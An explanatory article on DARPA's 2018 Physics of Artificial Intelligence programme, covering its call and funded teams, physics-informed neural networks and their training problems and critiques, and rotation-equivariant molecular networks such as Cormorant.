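# DARPA's Physics of Artificial Intelligence programme: building physical knowledge into machine learning

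## What DARPA asked for in 2018, and who took part

Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI) was a small research programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the part of the US Department of Defense that pays for early, risky research. In July 2018 the agency invited proposals for machine learning systems that had physical laws and other knowledge about the problem built in from the start. DARPA expected such systems to cope better with scarce or faulty data and to stay reliable in situations their training had not covered. Teams from universities and companies took part, and the programme has since ended.

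Most machine learning starts from examples alone. Someone who wants to predict where a thrown ball will land can record ten thousand throws and fit a model to them without writing down the law of gravity. PAI was based on the idea that building such laws into a machine learning system could improve it. Whether it does depends a good deal on where in the system the law goes.

### Networks, training and constraints

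A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Suppose an engineer wants to know how water moves in a square box whose lid slides steadily to one side and drags the water round. The network takes in a position (x, y) and gives out the sideways velocity u and the upward velocity v there. It calculates them in several layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple curved function to each sum. A deep neural network is one with many layers. Given enough weights, a network can imitate almost any relation between input and output, whether or not that relation is correct.

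Training sets the weights. The engineer measures the velocity at N places in the box and scores the network by its loss, a single number for how far the outputs lie from what they should be:

data loss = (1/N) × Σ [ (u_network − u_measured)² + (v_network − v_measured)² ]

Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For every weight, a computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. These slopes together form the gradient. The computer then moves every weight a little way downhill:

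new weights = old weights − step size × gradient

and it repeats this thousands of times.

A low loss shows only that the network fits the flow at the points where the engineer measured it. Generalization means predicting correctly on cases outside the training data, and some of those cases are harder than others. Predicting the flow halfway between two measurements is fairly easy, but predicting it for a lid that slides twice as fast as in any of the measurements is much harder, because the data don't determine the answer.

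Here prior knowledge can help, meaning whatever the engineer knows before seeing any data. Water barely compresses, so as much of it must flow out of any small region as flows in. In symbols:

∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y = 0

where ∂u/∂x is the rate at which u changes as one moves sideways, and ∂v/∂y the rate at which v changes as one moves up. An equation that relates a quantity's rates of change in space and time is a partial differential equation (PDE). Much of physics comes in this form, from the spread of heat to the weather.

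The engineer can put this law into the loss, as a penalty:

loss = data loss + λ × average of (∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y)²

The average can use any points in the box, since checking the equation requires no measurements, and λ sets how heavily training penalises violations. Training then balances the law against the data, so the finished network obeys the law only approximately, which makes this a soft constraint. A hard constraint is built into the form of the model. The engineer redesigns the network to output one quantity ψ, the stream function, and calculates the velocities from it as u = ∂ψ/∂y and v = −∂ψ/∂x. Substituting these into the equation turns the left side into ∂²ψ/∂x∂y − ∂²ψ/∂y∂x, which is zero for any smooth ψ, so the law holds exactly whatever the weights, even before training.

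Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania used this method on the box with the sliding lid in *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* (2020). It required more computation, because the remaining equations contained third derivatives of the network, but in their experience it was crucial for an accurate and unique solution. Their model enforced the other equations of fluid motion only through penalties, so a single model can combine both kinds of constraint.

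Hard constraints are not always the better choice. A penalty works for any equation you can write down, whereas a hard constraint needs someone to find the right form, and few laws have one as simple as ψ. A hard constraint can also build in a wrong assumption. If the water in the box is full of air bubbles, it compresses, and a network that cannot represent compression cannot fit measurements that show it.

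### The obstacles and the hypothesis

DARPA's original notice on the government contracting site FedBizOpps is offline, but the text of *The Physics of Artificial Intelligence (PAI)* survives in a third-party version in StratML, an XML format for strategic plans. Owen Ambur submitted that version and announced it on a web-standards mailing list four days after the call came out (Ambur 2018). It breaks DARPA's prose into "goals", "objectives" and "values", and ellipses mark a few gaps. The substance still looks sound, because Intelligence Community News' *DARPA issues disruption opportunity for new AI concepts* reprinted the opening paragraph and funding terms in the same words, and Route Fifty's *DARPA wants AI with baked-in physics knowledge* summarises the same hypothesis and three objectives.

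The call opened with a complaint. Commercial AI was advancing fast, DARPA wrote, yet nobody had managed to work it into the most transformative military applications. The agency listed its reasons:

- Defence applications demand high levels of trust, safety and guaranteed performance. Useful guarantees were hard to get, and it was hard even to know what questions one could put to an AI system and whether the answers made sense.
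- Deep learning had had little success in causal, predictive modelling of complex nonlinear dynamic systems. These are systems that change over time and whose responses are out of proportion to their causes, such as turbulent air around a wing.
- Machine learning had acknowledged difficulties with incomplete, sparse and noisy data.
- Image recognition was open to adversarial spoofing, in which someone alters an input on purpose so that the system misreads it.
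- AI struggled with "open world" problems, where the surroundings are unstructured and part of the situation is hidden. Games are the opposite case, with known rules and a fully visible state.

DARPA attributed several of these to the difficulty of getting deep networks to generalize far beyond their training data. Deep networks were extremely good at approximating arbitrary functions, and given enough data, computers could by then train networks a hundred layers deep with up to millions of weights. The trained networks could answer questions close to those in the training set, and some had been successfully adapted to new tasks. DARPA also complained that deep networks were in general not generative, meaning that they sorted data into classes without modelling the process that produces the data. It conceded that generative networks existed and were used in specialized domains. The complaint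 about generative modelling is now the most dated part of DARPA's diagnosis, because generative models have since become central to the field.

DARPA hypothesised that building in physics from the outset would overcome many of these challenges, "especially in physically-grounded application domains". It said conventional learning algorithms built on deep networks were unlikely to meet the programme's goals by themselves, but proposers could use deep networks as one component among several.

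The reasoning is strong for some of the obstacles. A conservation law holds for the fast lid as well as the slow one, so it gives noise-free information about the cases missing from the data. This helps directly with sparse data and with predicting physical systems. It helps much less with spoofed images, because no law of physics determines what a photograph of a truck looks like, although the geometry of cameras and radar helps somewhat. A hard constraint guarantees only that the constraint itself is met, so a network that conserves water exactly can still put the whirlpool in the wrong corner of the box. The reasoning therefore depends heavily on DARPA's qualification about physically grounded domains.

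DARPA used "physics" as shorthand for a wide range of knowledge that it wanted to build into machine learning. This included scientific knowledge, conservation laws and other physical constraints, statistical models, logical inference, and "linguistic or physical grammars", which are rules for how parts combine into wholes. It also included topological knowledge, meaning facts about shape and connection that stay true when an object is stretched, and symmetries, which are changes that leave the physics the same. For example, rotating a molecule does not change its energy. DARPA encouraged hybrid architectures that place physical models inside a generative core or build symmetries into the network. It also encouraged operator-theoretic spectral methods, which break a complicated motion into simple components that each grow, fade or oscillate at their own rate.

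All this belonged to what DARPA called the "third wave" of AI. In DARPA's *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018), the first wave is AI that follows rules and the second is statistical learning, the kind described above. Third-wave systems would adapt to context as situations change. The PAI call described them a little differently, as systems that would acquire new knowledge through "generative contextual and explanatory models". The label describes what DARPA hoped machines would do but leaves the method open, which may be why the list of admissible knowledge was so long.

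### Three objectives

DARPA set every project the same three tasks, beginning with a prototype that makes the best combined use of observational and experimental data, simulated data and prior knowledge. The agency preferred reusable building blocks that would not need retraining for each narrow domain or new set of questions. It wanted the model to capture the structure of whatever generates the data, not just sort the data into classes.

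The second task was a demonstration, using either simulated or real data, in an application that mattered to the Department of Defense. DARPA's examples were predictive control of nonlinear systems, satellite and radar image processing, modelling of systems with very many variables, and scientific discovery by people and machines together.

The remaining task was to establish the prototype's fundamental performance limits. DARPA asked each team to describe its approach under these heads:

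- accuracy;
- generalizability, by which DARPA meant correct prediction of behaviour that the training data did not cover, or good performance in a different domain;
- robustness, whether the trouble comes from noise, from too few data or from deliberate spoofing;
- data and computational requirements.

DARPA also asked teams to compare their physics-aware approach quantitatively with current practice. This requirement is the most useful part of the call for judging PAI afterwards, because it ties the hypothesis to measurable results. A team whose method improves accuracy but needs a hundred times the computing has to report both figures.

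The surviving text sets no numerical targets, so there is no clear way to say whether a project passed or failed. It also doesn't define "current practice". For a machine learning researcher, current practice in the water-box problem is an ordinary neural network fitted to measurements. An engineer would more likely run a conventional numerical solver, a program that divides the box into a fine grid and calculates the flow in each cell from the known equations, without any training. Beating the ordinary network when data are scarce is fairly easy, but beating the solver on speed or accuracy is harder, so a paper's results can look impressive or disappointing depending on which comparison it uses.

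### The programme's terms, and a common mislabelling

DARPA issued the call for PAI under its *Program Announcement for Disruptioneering* (2018), numbered DARPA-PA-18-01. In February 2018, that announcement created a quick route to small awards within one DARPA office, the Defense Sciences Office. The aim was to go from an idea to a new investment in less than 90 days. The office would publish "Disruption Opportunities", calls that stay open for at least 30 days and describe rapid projects in two phases. The PAI call was one of these, and it was open from 6 July to 6 August 2018. People often group PAI with AI Exploration (AIE), DARPA's better-known series of fast AI calls, but PAI came before that series and under a different announcement.

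AI Exploration followed on 20 July, two weeks after the PAI call. DARPA openly based it on Disruptioneering and extended the scheme to the whole agency. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) is numbered DARPA-PA-18-02, and calls in the series add a suffix to that number. For example, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Research Associate (AIRA)* (2018), issued by the same Defense Sciences Office in September, is DARPA-PA-18-02-02. PAI has no such number, but it is easy to mistake for part of the series because the terms are nearly identical: two phases, 18 months and up to $1 million per award.

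DARPA's call set a ceiling of $1,000,000 for each award, which would take the form of an "Other Transaction", a flexible kind of agreement outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Route Fifty reported an 18-month, two-phase programme with "a total of $1 million" available, but that figure must be the limit per award, because one team announced a $1 million grant and other teams also received money.

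These are modest sums for testing a hypothesis about the future of AI, but DARPA meant Disruption Opportunities only to establish whether an idea was feasible and whether the area was ready for more investment. A team with eighteen months and a million dollars can produce a method, some papers and a demonstration on a simulated problem, but it would be unreasonable to expect a working defence system.

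### Who took part

DARPA's programme page, *PAI*, does not list the teams that took part. The list has to come from the teams' announcements and the acknowledgements in their papers, and is probably incomplete.

The best-documented award went to the University at Buffalo and PARC, a research company in Palo Alto that Xerox then owned. The grant's principal investigator was Rahul Rai, a mechanical engineer at Buffalo, and Ion Matei coordinated PARC's side. PARC (2019) described the aim as hybrid methods that join equation-based models of physical systems to deep networks, for cases where the equations are imperfect and the data sparse and noisy. This is more realistic than the water box, where the law is exact and the only problem is too few measurements. Rai's example, in University at Buffalo's *DARPA awards UB engineers $1 million to ‘teach’ physics to AI systems* (2019), was a drone that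 has to avoid a bird. Adding some physics of how birds fly to the weather and sensor data should help the drone avoid the bird more reliably, and Rai expected the combined models to need less data than purely data-driven ones. In Digitalisation World's *DARPA selects PARC and University at Buffalo for physics of AI research*, Matei criticized purely statistical models because their outputs can contradict known physical laws. Rai and Matei were describing their plans at the start of the work and had no results to report yet.

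The engineering firm SC Solutions was on a team that won first-phase funding. It proposed deep networks that estimate the state of a changing system from live measurements and pass the estimates to a control algorithm, in a loop. Prior knowledge would act as a "regularization agent", narrowing the solutions that training can settle on. The firm describes the network's output as "enforced by the physics equations". That wording is rather strong if the regularizer is a penalty in the loss, as it usually is, because a penalty still permits small violations of the equations, and the controller has to allow for them.

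Three universities appear in acknowledgements that name the programme:

- At the University of Pennsylvania, PAI supported research on physics-informed neural networks, which put a differential equation into the loss as a penalty. *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks* names the programme in full, with a grant number.
- The University of Chicago's *Cormorant* (2019) credits a DARPA "Physics of AI" grant. It is a network for predicting the properties of molecules, with rotation symmetry built in as a hard constraint.
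- At Caltech, *Competitive Gradient Descent* (2019) lists "Darpa PAI" among several sources of support for Anima Anandkumar. The paper is about gradient descent for two players with opposed goals, a problem that comes up when one trains certain generative networks. It has no physical law in it, so the connection with PAI's hypothesis is loose.

A University of Maryland group probably took part in PAI, but this is unconfirmed. The group uses machine learning to correct an imperfect physical model and forecast chaotic systems, which fits the programme's subject. Its paper *Combining Machine Learning with Knowledge-Based Modeling for Scalable Forecasting and Subgrid-Scale Closure* (2020) acknowledges a contract under DARPA-PA-18-01, the announcement that covered PAI, but does not name the programme. If two zeros were dropped from the contract number, HR111890044, it is ten away from Pennsylvania's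 HR00111890034. However, the same announcement could cover any other Disruption Opportunity from that office, and the closeness of the contract numbers is weak evidence.

DARPA has given no public account of how the programme turned out. It marks the programme as complete on a page that it no longer maintains and that lists no results, and a search by the programme's name turns up no final report or outside evaluation. The agency's annual budget books may have an entry for PAI, but it would more likely record spending than findings. The comparisons with current practice that DARPA required of each team may be in unpublished project reports. The public record consists of the teams' papers and the work that other researchers have built on them.

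DARPA still wanted guarantees after the programme ended. In *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), it called for mathematical guarantees on the performance of generative AI and wrote that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist".

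## Physics as a penalty during training: physics-informed neural networks

PAI researchers at the University of Pennsylvania studied physics-informed neural networks (PINNs), which treat a differential equation as a soft constraint. Maziar Raissi, Paris Perdikaris and George Karniadakis set out the usual form of PINNs in a 2019 paper, and other researchers quickly adopted the method. In January 2020, Sifan Wang, Yujun Teng and Perdikaris released *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in physics-informed neural networks*, which examines why PINNs often fail to train properly.

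### How the equation gets into the loss

The study's simplest example is the Poisson equation in one dimension:

u″(x) = g(x) for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) and u(1) known

You can think of u as the steady temperature along a metal rod, with g describing how the rod gains or loses heat along its length. The second derivative, u″, is the rate at which the slope of u changes.

A conventional solver would calculate u at a row of grid points. In a PINN, the network represents the solution. It takes in a position x and outputs f(x), an estimate of the temperature there. To check the estimate against the equation, the computer needs f″, which it gets by automatic differentiation. A network is a long chain of simple operations with known derivatives, and the computer combines those derivatives using the chain rule of calculus. The result is exact apart from rounding and, as Sophiya, Maleki and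 colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Analysis of PINNs*, the computer doesn't have to estimate slopes from neighbouring points.

The difference f″(x) − g(x) is the residual, which is zero wherever the network satisfies the equation. The loss adds the residual to the misfit at the ends of the rod:

loss = average of (f″(x) − g(x))² over points inside + average of (f(x) − u(x))² over the two ends

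As in the water box, the points inside need no measurements. A problem that changes over time needs another term for the starting state.

Training has to make both terms small, because the equation alone has infinitely many solutions. If u is a solution, so is u + a + bx for any numbers a and b, since the second derivative of a straight line is zero. Only the temperatures at the two ends determine a and b.

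### Why training neglects the boundary

Wang, Teng and Perdikaris chose g so that the exact solution was u = sin(Cx), where a larger C means faster oscillation. Differentiating sin(Cx) twice gives −C² sin(Cx). A small error in the network's output can therefore produce a residual about C² times as large. The gradient of the squared residual is proportional to the residual times its rate of change with respect to the network's weights. That rate can also be of order C², so the gradient can be of order C⁴.

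The team derived this as a bound for a network already close to the right answer. The boundary term's gradient stays below a limit that doesn't depend on C, while the limit on the residual term's gradient grows as C⁴, so doubling C multiplies it by 16. The team also trained PINNs for several values of C and recorded the gradients, because an upper limit doesn't prove that the gradient gets that large. The imbalance grew with C, and the solutions got worse.

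Gradient descent adds the two gradients before each step, so the larger one determines almost the whole step. For the rod, training would find a curve that satisfies the physics very well, because it bends the right way everywhere, but has the wrong temperatures at its ends.

The team found a related problem called stiffness, in which the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature of the loss, because larger steps overshoot in the steep directions. In a two-dimensional test, the curvature of the residual term reached about 100,000, which would limit the step size to about 0.00002. Steps that small make hardly any progress in the flat directions.

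### The repair

The team's main remedy was to multiply the boundary term by a weight λ and keep adjusting it during training. Every ten steps, the computer compares the gradients:

target λ = largest slope of the residual loss ÷ average slope of the boundary loss

Both slopes are absolute values, taken over all the network's weights. If the largest slope of the residual loss is 50 and the average slope of the boundary loss is 0.1, the target is 500. The program moves λ towards the target with a running average, because individual values fluctuate. Each boundary or starting condition gets its own λ.

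The team also changed the network's architecture. Two extra layers turn the input coordinates into two long lists of numbers, U and V. Each hidden layer then calculates proportions Z and outputs the mixture (1 − Z) × U + Z × V. This carries the coordinates directly to every layer and lets the network multiply them together. The new architecture contains no physics, but it cut the largest curvature to about a third.

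The team chose each test solution first and then worked out the equation it satisfies, so the exact answer was known. The Helmholtz equation, solved here on a square, describes waves of a single frequency, and the Klein–Gordon equation is a wave equation from quantum physics. Errors are relative to the size of the true solution. All the networks have five hidden layers of 50 units, and the Helmholtz figures are averages over ten random starts.

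| Version | Helmholtz error | Klein–Gordon error | Klein–Gordon training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PINN | 14.0% | 17.9% | 200 s |
| Reweighted loss | 0.74% | 1.06% | 200 s |
| New architecture | 1.97% | 1.97% | 760 s |
| Both changes | 0.25% | 0.28% | 1,040 s |

Reweighting gives most of the improvement without visibly lengthening training. The two changes together cut the error by a factor of 55 to 65, but training takes five times as long. The original PINN's Helmholtz error also varied widely, from 8% to 31% across nine network sizes, and making the network larger did not reliably reduce it.

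The diagnosis has held up well, but reweighting only partly solved the problem. In *Dual-Balancing for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) call the reweighting a foundational contribution but still list unbalanced losses as a leading cause of failure. They object that the method compares each condition only with the residual. Once the network fits an easy condition, that condition's gradient shrinks and its weight rises sharply, so training concentrates on something the network has already learned. The weights can also spike, sometimes beyond what the computer can represent. They instead give more weight to conditions whose loss is falling slowly.

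### The box with the sliding lid

The Pennsylvania team's last test was the water box, at a speed low enough for the flow to settle into a steady pattern. They first had the network output the two velocities and the pressure. The loss had five terms: two for the equations of motion, one for incompressibility and two for the velocities at the walls. All four versions of the PINN failed, including the one with both repairs.

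They then switched to the stream function ψ, which makes the flow exactly incompressible. All three repaired versions now came close to the reference flow, and the best had an error of 3%. The original PINN still failed. In this experiment, an accurate result required both the hard constraint and better training for the remaining penalties.

The team suggested that a flow that only roughly satisfies incompressibility and the wall conditions may not be unique. This is plausible, since many wrong curves also satisfy the equation in the rod example. The stream function removes a large class of wrong answers before training starts. However, the team tested only one flow at one speed, and the result doesn't rule out that a better penalty scheme would have worked. The safest conclusion is that a law with a convenient exact form is better built in, with penalties used for the rest.

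The study covered only some of what DARPA asked teams to measure. It reported accuracy and, for one problem, computing time. It did not test noise, sparse measurements or deliberate spoofing, since every boundary value was exact and the team could sample as many points as it liked. It also did not test the stricter kind of generalization. A standard PINN trained for one lid speed gives the flow for that speed only and must be retrained for a faster lid, although some later PINNs take such a quantity as an extra input. The study treated the original PINN as "current practice" and used a conventional solver only to provide the correct flow in the box.

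### Against conventional solvers

PINNs do badly in that last comparison. In a forward problem, the equation and its conditions are known and only the solution is missing. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, say that PINNs are orders of magnitude slower than standard solvers on forward problems and often fail to converge even on toy examples. In the Pennsylvania work, the best PINN needed 17 minutes on a laptop for a wave in one dimension, a problem that usually takes a conventional solver less than a second.

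McGreivy and Hakim looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve an equation related to fluids and compared its speed with a standard solver's. They left out PINNs because they considered it already well known how PINNs compare with standard solvers, so their main finding is about other machine learning methods. They counted a comparison as fair only if it was made at equal accuracy or equal running time, and against an efficient solver. Of 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 60 (79%) broke at least one of these rules. They then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which outperformed the machine learning method in seven. They chose mostly well-known papers on simple geometries, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

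McGreivy had come to the subject through PINNs. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he recalls replacing an example from the 2019 paper with another very simple equation, from plasma physics. The PINN worked only after a lot of tuning, and on a slightly harder equation no amount of tuning helped. He never published these failures as a paper, and suspects that many others didn't publish theirs either. This is one person's experience, but it matches the Pennsylvania results, where the original PINN failed on every problem that was at all demanding.

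The replies that McGreivy quotes are about machine learning solvers in general. Lorena Barba, who had already criticised poor practice in the field, saw the review as solid evidence for her concerns. Stephan Hoyer of Google Research said it summed up why he had moved on to weather and climate. Johannes Brandstetter, who co-founded a company that sells AI-driven simulation, argued that complex industrial problems might give better results than the simple ones in the review. He may be right, but testing this would require fair comparisons on industrial problems.

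In *Breaking the Precision Ceiling in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Lee, Chau and colleagues (2025) report an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ for a vibrating beam, which they describe as 15 to 500 times better than traditional methods. But their network only adds corrections to a sum of ten vibration patterns, each of which already solves the beam equation exactly. Much of the accuracy may come from those patterns, which engineers can calculate without training.

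### Inverse problems

The case for PINNs is stronger in inverse problems, which use measurements of the solution to find an unknown quantity in the equation. An engineer might know the temperature at six points along a rod and want to find how well it conducts heat. The PINN needs hardly any change, because the conductivity becomes one more adjustable number and training reduces both the residual and the misfit with the measurements. Inverse problems also match DARPA's complaint about sparse and noisy data much more closely than the Pennsylvania tests did.

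A recent example comes from nuclear fusion, where engineers need to know how easily heat moves across the magnetic field in the thin outer layer of a plasma. This property, the perpendicular energy conductivity, affects how concentrated the heat is when it reaches the wall. It is hard to derive from theory because it depends largely on turbulence. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks to Infer the Perpendicular Energy Conductivity*, Gallego, Protopapas and colleagues (2026) trained three networks at once, for temperature, density, and the conductivity as a function of both. On synthetic data with a known answer, the errors were below 10% in the region the data covered. The team then made a first estimate from a small set of real measurements on the TJ-II stellarator, a fusion device in Spain.

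Gallego and colleagues call the real application exploratory, which seems right. Nobody knows the true conductivity there, and they describe the equation in the loss as a strong simplification. If the equation is wrong, training can adjust the conductivity to compensate, which hides the error.

Researchers still disagree about whether PINNs are the best tool for such problems. McGreivy and Hakim grant that PINNs have had some success with inverse problems but think they don't outperform methods that fit the unknown quantity on a grid. In his later essay, McGreivy says he doesn't know which side is right. Recovering a known conductivity to within 10% shows that the method can work, but a direct comparison would be needed to show that it beats a grid-based fit.

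### The search for singularities

Some of the most impressive PINN results of 2025 came from pure mathematics, in the search for singularities in the equations of fluid flow. A singularity, or blow-up, occurs when some quantity in a smooth flow, such as the steepness of a change in velocity, becomes infinite in a finite time. Real water doesn't do this, so a singularity marks where the equations stop describing the fluid. Some singularities are unstable, meaning that the slightest change in the starting flow prevents them. An ordinary simulation that steps forward in time is nearly useless for finding these, because its rounding errors grow and push the flow off course.

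Google DeepMind and a group of academic mathematicians got round this by removing time from the problem. In one simplified model of a fluid, they looked for a blow-up at time t = 1 of the form

ω(x, t) = Ω(y) / (1 − t), with y = x / (1 − t)^(1+λ)

where ω is the vorticity, a measure of spin. As t approaches 1, the spin grows without limit and the pattern shrinks towards x = 0, but its shape Ω stays the same. What remains is an equation for Ω alone, which has smooth solutions only for certain values of λ. The PINN has to find the shape and λ together.

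In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025), Yongji Wang, Bennani and colleagues report several new unstable singularities, including three for the Boussinesq equations, which closely resemble the equations for three-dimensional flow of a frictionless fluid next to a wall. For two solutions of the simplified model, the largest residual was about 10⁻¹³, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. This precision matters because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a true solution lies close to a very good approximate one, using a computer to keep track of every rounding error.

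Wang and colleagues' PINN differed greatly from the plain 2019 version. They built the known symmetries and the behaviour far from the singularity into the network as hard constraints, and left only the equation as a penalty. They also replaced gradient descent with a Gauss–Newton method, which estimates the curvature of the loss and uses it to choose each step. The Pennsylvania researchers had suspected that gradient descent was a poor choice for stiff problems, but had left the alternatives to later work. Wang and colleagues told critics that they were not using PINNs as general-purpose solvers and claimed no advantage in speed. This is a fair answer, since their aim was to find previously unknown solutions.

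Unbalanced losses were a problem here too. In a follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks*, Wang, Léger and colleagues (2025) found that training stalled on solutions with very steep regions. Giving those regions more weight, the obvious remedy, failed and could make things worse. Giving them less weight, by dividing the residual by the local steepness of the solution, helped. Before this change, PINNs with different random starts all reached residuals of about 10⁻⁶ on one problem, yet their solutions differed from one another by about 10⁻⁴, so a low residual alone is not enough to judge a PINN's accuracy. With the change, the differences fell to about 10⁻⁸. The new method also moved the estimate of λ for one earlier solution from 0.4703 to 0.4713.

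In September 2026 Anima Anandkumar announced a candidate singularity in *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026). It concerns a harder case, a frictionless fluid in open space with no walls or outside force. PAI had helped to fund her earlier work at Caltech. PINNs had failed on this problem before, often because they settled on a trivial solution, so her group combined several constraints to steer training away from it. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the candidate promising and apparently stable in numerical tests, but noted that a rigorous proof of stability was still missing and might take enormous effort. A proof would be surprising, because Wang, Bennani and colleagues had written that singularities in open space were expected to be unstable.

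Anandkumar argued that physics-informed methods were critical for such research because large language models lack physical grounding. Strong evidence that other methods can also work came the same week. An internal OpenAI system proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, can blow up, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) came with a computer-checked version of the proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author of both 2025 PINN papers, and Levent Alpöge also proved blow-up for a frictionless fluid under a smooth outside force, with a lot of help from AI and without searching for a fixed shape. As Tao explains, their method adds smaller and smaller ripples to a flow, timed so that each set takes over from the one before.

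In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted another paper on Navier–Stokes blow-up, this time with no outside force, the version of the problem that many mathematicians care about most. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* that the argument depends on a numerical calculation the two had not yet released, so it is too early to say whether PINNs played any part.

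## Physics in the network's structure: rotation symmetry in molecular models

Brandon Anderson, Truong-Son Hy and Risi Kondor at the University of Chicago took up the PAI call's suggestion of building in symmetries. Their molecular network, *Cormorant*, is built so that rotating a molecule cannot change the predicted energy.

Chemists want such networks because calculating atomic forces from quantum mechanics is slow. Simulating how a molecule moves requires the force on every atom at every time step. Density functional theory (DFT), a widely used approximation to quantum mechanics, gives good estimates of forces and energies but is hard to use for more than a few hundred atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model that learns from DFT results to estimate the energy from the atoms' types and positions in a small fraction of the time.

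### Invariance and equivariance

Write x for the positions of all the atoms, R for a rotation and E for the energy. The energy is invariant, meaning that rotation leaves it unchanged:

E(R·x) = E(x)

The force on an atom is an arrow, so it turns with the molecule. This property is equivariance (*Cormorant* uses the word "covariance"):

f(R·x) = R·f(x)

The easiest way to make a network invariant is to give it only the distances between atoms. Rotation doesn't change these distances, so it can't change anything the network calculates from them. SchNet, one of the networks the Chicago team compared with *Cormorant*, works this way.

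But many forces between atoms depend on direction. Two molecules that each have a positive and a negative end attract or repel each other depending on how they are turned. If the arrows p and q describe the two molecules' charge separation and r is the arrow from one to the other, with length |r|, their energy is proportional to

p·q / |r|³ − 3 (p·r)(q·r) / |r|⁵

This formula contains vectors, but it multiplies them together so that the result is a plain number. The Chicago team wanted a network that could learn such terms, including ones with no known formula. The network therefore had to carry directions through its layers and turn them into plain numbers only at the end.

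### Spherical tensors and the Clebsch–Gordan product

The outputs of a layer are called activations. In an ordinary network they are a list of numbers, while in *Cormorant* each activation is a set of spherical tensors. A spherical tensor of order ℓ is a list of 2ℓ + 1 numbers that mix only with one another, by a fixed rule, when the molecule rotates. A tensor of order 0, or scalar, is a single number that stays the same. A tensor of order 1 has three numbers and rotates like an arrow. A tensor of order 2 has five and can describe how a cloud of charge is stretched or flattened. The Chicago team used orders up to 3, with 16 tensors of each order in an activation.

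A layer may only use operations that respect these rules. It can add tensors of the same order with any weights, because rotating two arrows and then adding them gives the same result as adding them and then rotating. The next step in an ordinary network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, which can break these rules. Suppose the function replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves the arrow (1, 0, 0) unchanged, but if the molecule makes a half turn, the arrow becomes (−1, 0, 0) and the function turns it into (0, 0, 0).

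*Cormorant* replaces that step with the Clebsch–Gordan product, which comes from quantum physics. This product multiplies every component of one spherical tensor by every component of another, then combines the results into new spherical tensors. Tensors of orders ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ give one new tensor of each order from |ℓ₁ − ℓ₂| to ℓ₁ + ℓ₂.

The smallest interesting case is two arrows, a and b. They have nine products, a₁b₁, a₁b₂ and so on up to a₃b₃, and these split into 1 + 3 + 5:

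- one scalar, a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃;
- the three components of the cross product, a×b = (a₂b₃ − a₃b₂, a₃b₁ − a₁b₃, a₁b₂ − a₂b₁);
- five independent numbers in the matrix S, whose entry in row i and column j is (aᵢbⱼ + aⱼbᵢ)/2, minus (a·b)/3 if i = j.

S is symmetric, so it has at most six distinct entries, and its diagonal sums to zero, so only five of them are independent. The three pieces together determine all nine products.

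For a = (1, 0, 0) and b = (1, 1, 0), the scalar is 1 and the cross product is (0, 0, 1). The diagonal of S is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), and its entry in row 1, column 2 is 1/2. A quarter turn about the third axis gives a = (0, 1, 0) and b = (−1, 1, 0). The scalar is still 1, and the cross product doesn't change because it lies along the axis. The diagonal of S becomes (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), and the entry in row 1, column 2 becomes −1/2. The five numbers in S have changed among themselves without affecting the scalar or the cross product.

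In *Cormorant*, every atom starts with scalars that describe its type. For each atom, a layer combines every neighbour's activation with spherical tensors for the neighbour's direction, scaled by a learned function of its distance, and adds up the results. The layer also multiplies the atom's own activation by itself. Learned weights then mix tensors of the same order. The final part of the network forms scalars from all the layers and calculates the energy from those alone.

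Invariance follows because rotating the molecule rotates the directions between atoms, every operation passes that rotation on by the fixed rule, and scalars don't change under rotation. As with the stream function in the water box, this holds for any weights.

### What the Chicago team tested

The team's main test used MD-17, a collection of DFT simulations of eight small molecules. For each molecule, they trained on 50,000 snapshots of the moving atoms and tested on another 10,000. *Cormorant* had the lowest average energy error on all eight. For aspirin its error was 0.098 kcal/mol, against 0.120 for SchNet and 0.201 for another network, DeepMD. For uracil it was 0.023, against 0.085 for the next best method.

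Despite its built-in rotation symmetry, *Cormorant* had mixed results on QM9, a dataset of about 134,000 small molecules in their resting shapes, with twelve properties to predict. It did best on a few properties, such as heat capacity, and was close to the best on some others. It was 43% to 57% worse than SchNet on three of the energies. On R², a measure of how far the electrons spread out (not the statistic of the same name), its error was 0.961, about 13 times SchNet's 0.073.

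This is a rather weak test of DARPA's hypothesis. Fifty thousand snapshots of one small molecule are not sparse data, and the methods compared had training sets of different sizes. SchNet is also rotation-invariant, so its results can't show how much a network gains from having the symmetry at all. The team did not test noise or spoofing. They trained on energies without forces and left the use of *Cormorant* in simulations to future work.

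Simon Batzner and colleagues provided better evidence on data efficiency in 2022 with NequIP, an equivariant potential. They found that as the training set grows, the error falls faster for equivariant networks than for others. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) confirmed this on a much larger dataset.

### Learning the symmetry from data

The alternative to building in a symmetry is data augmentation. The engineer adds rotated copies of the training molecules, with the same energies and correspondingly rotated forces, and an ordinary network has to learn the symmetry from these examples.

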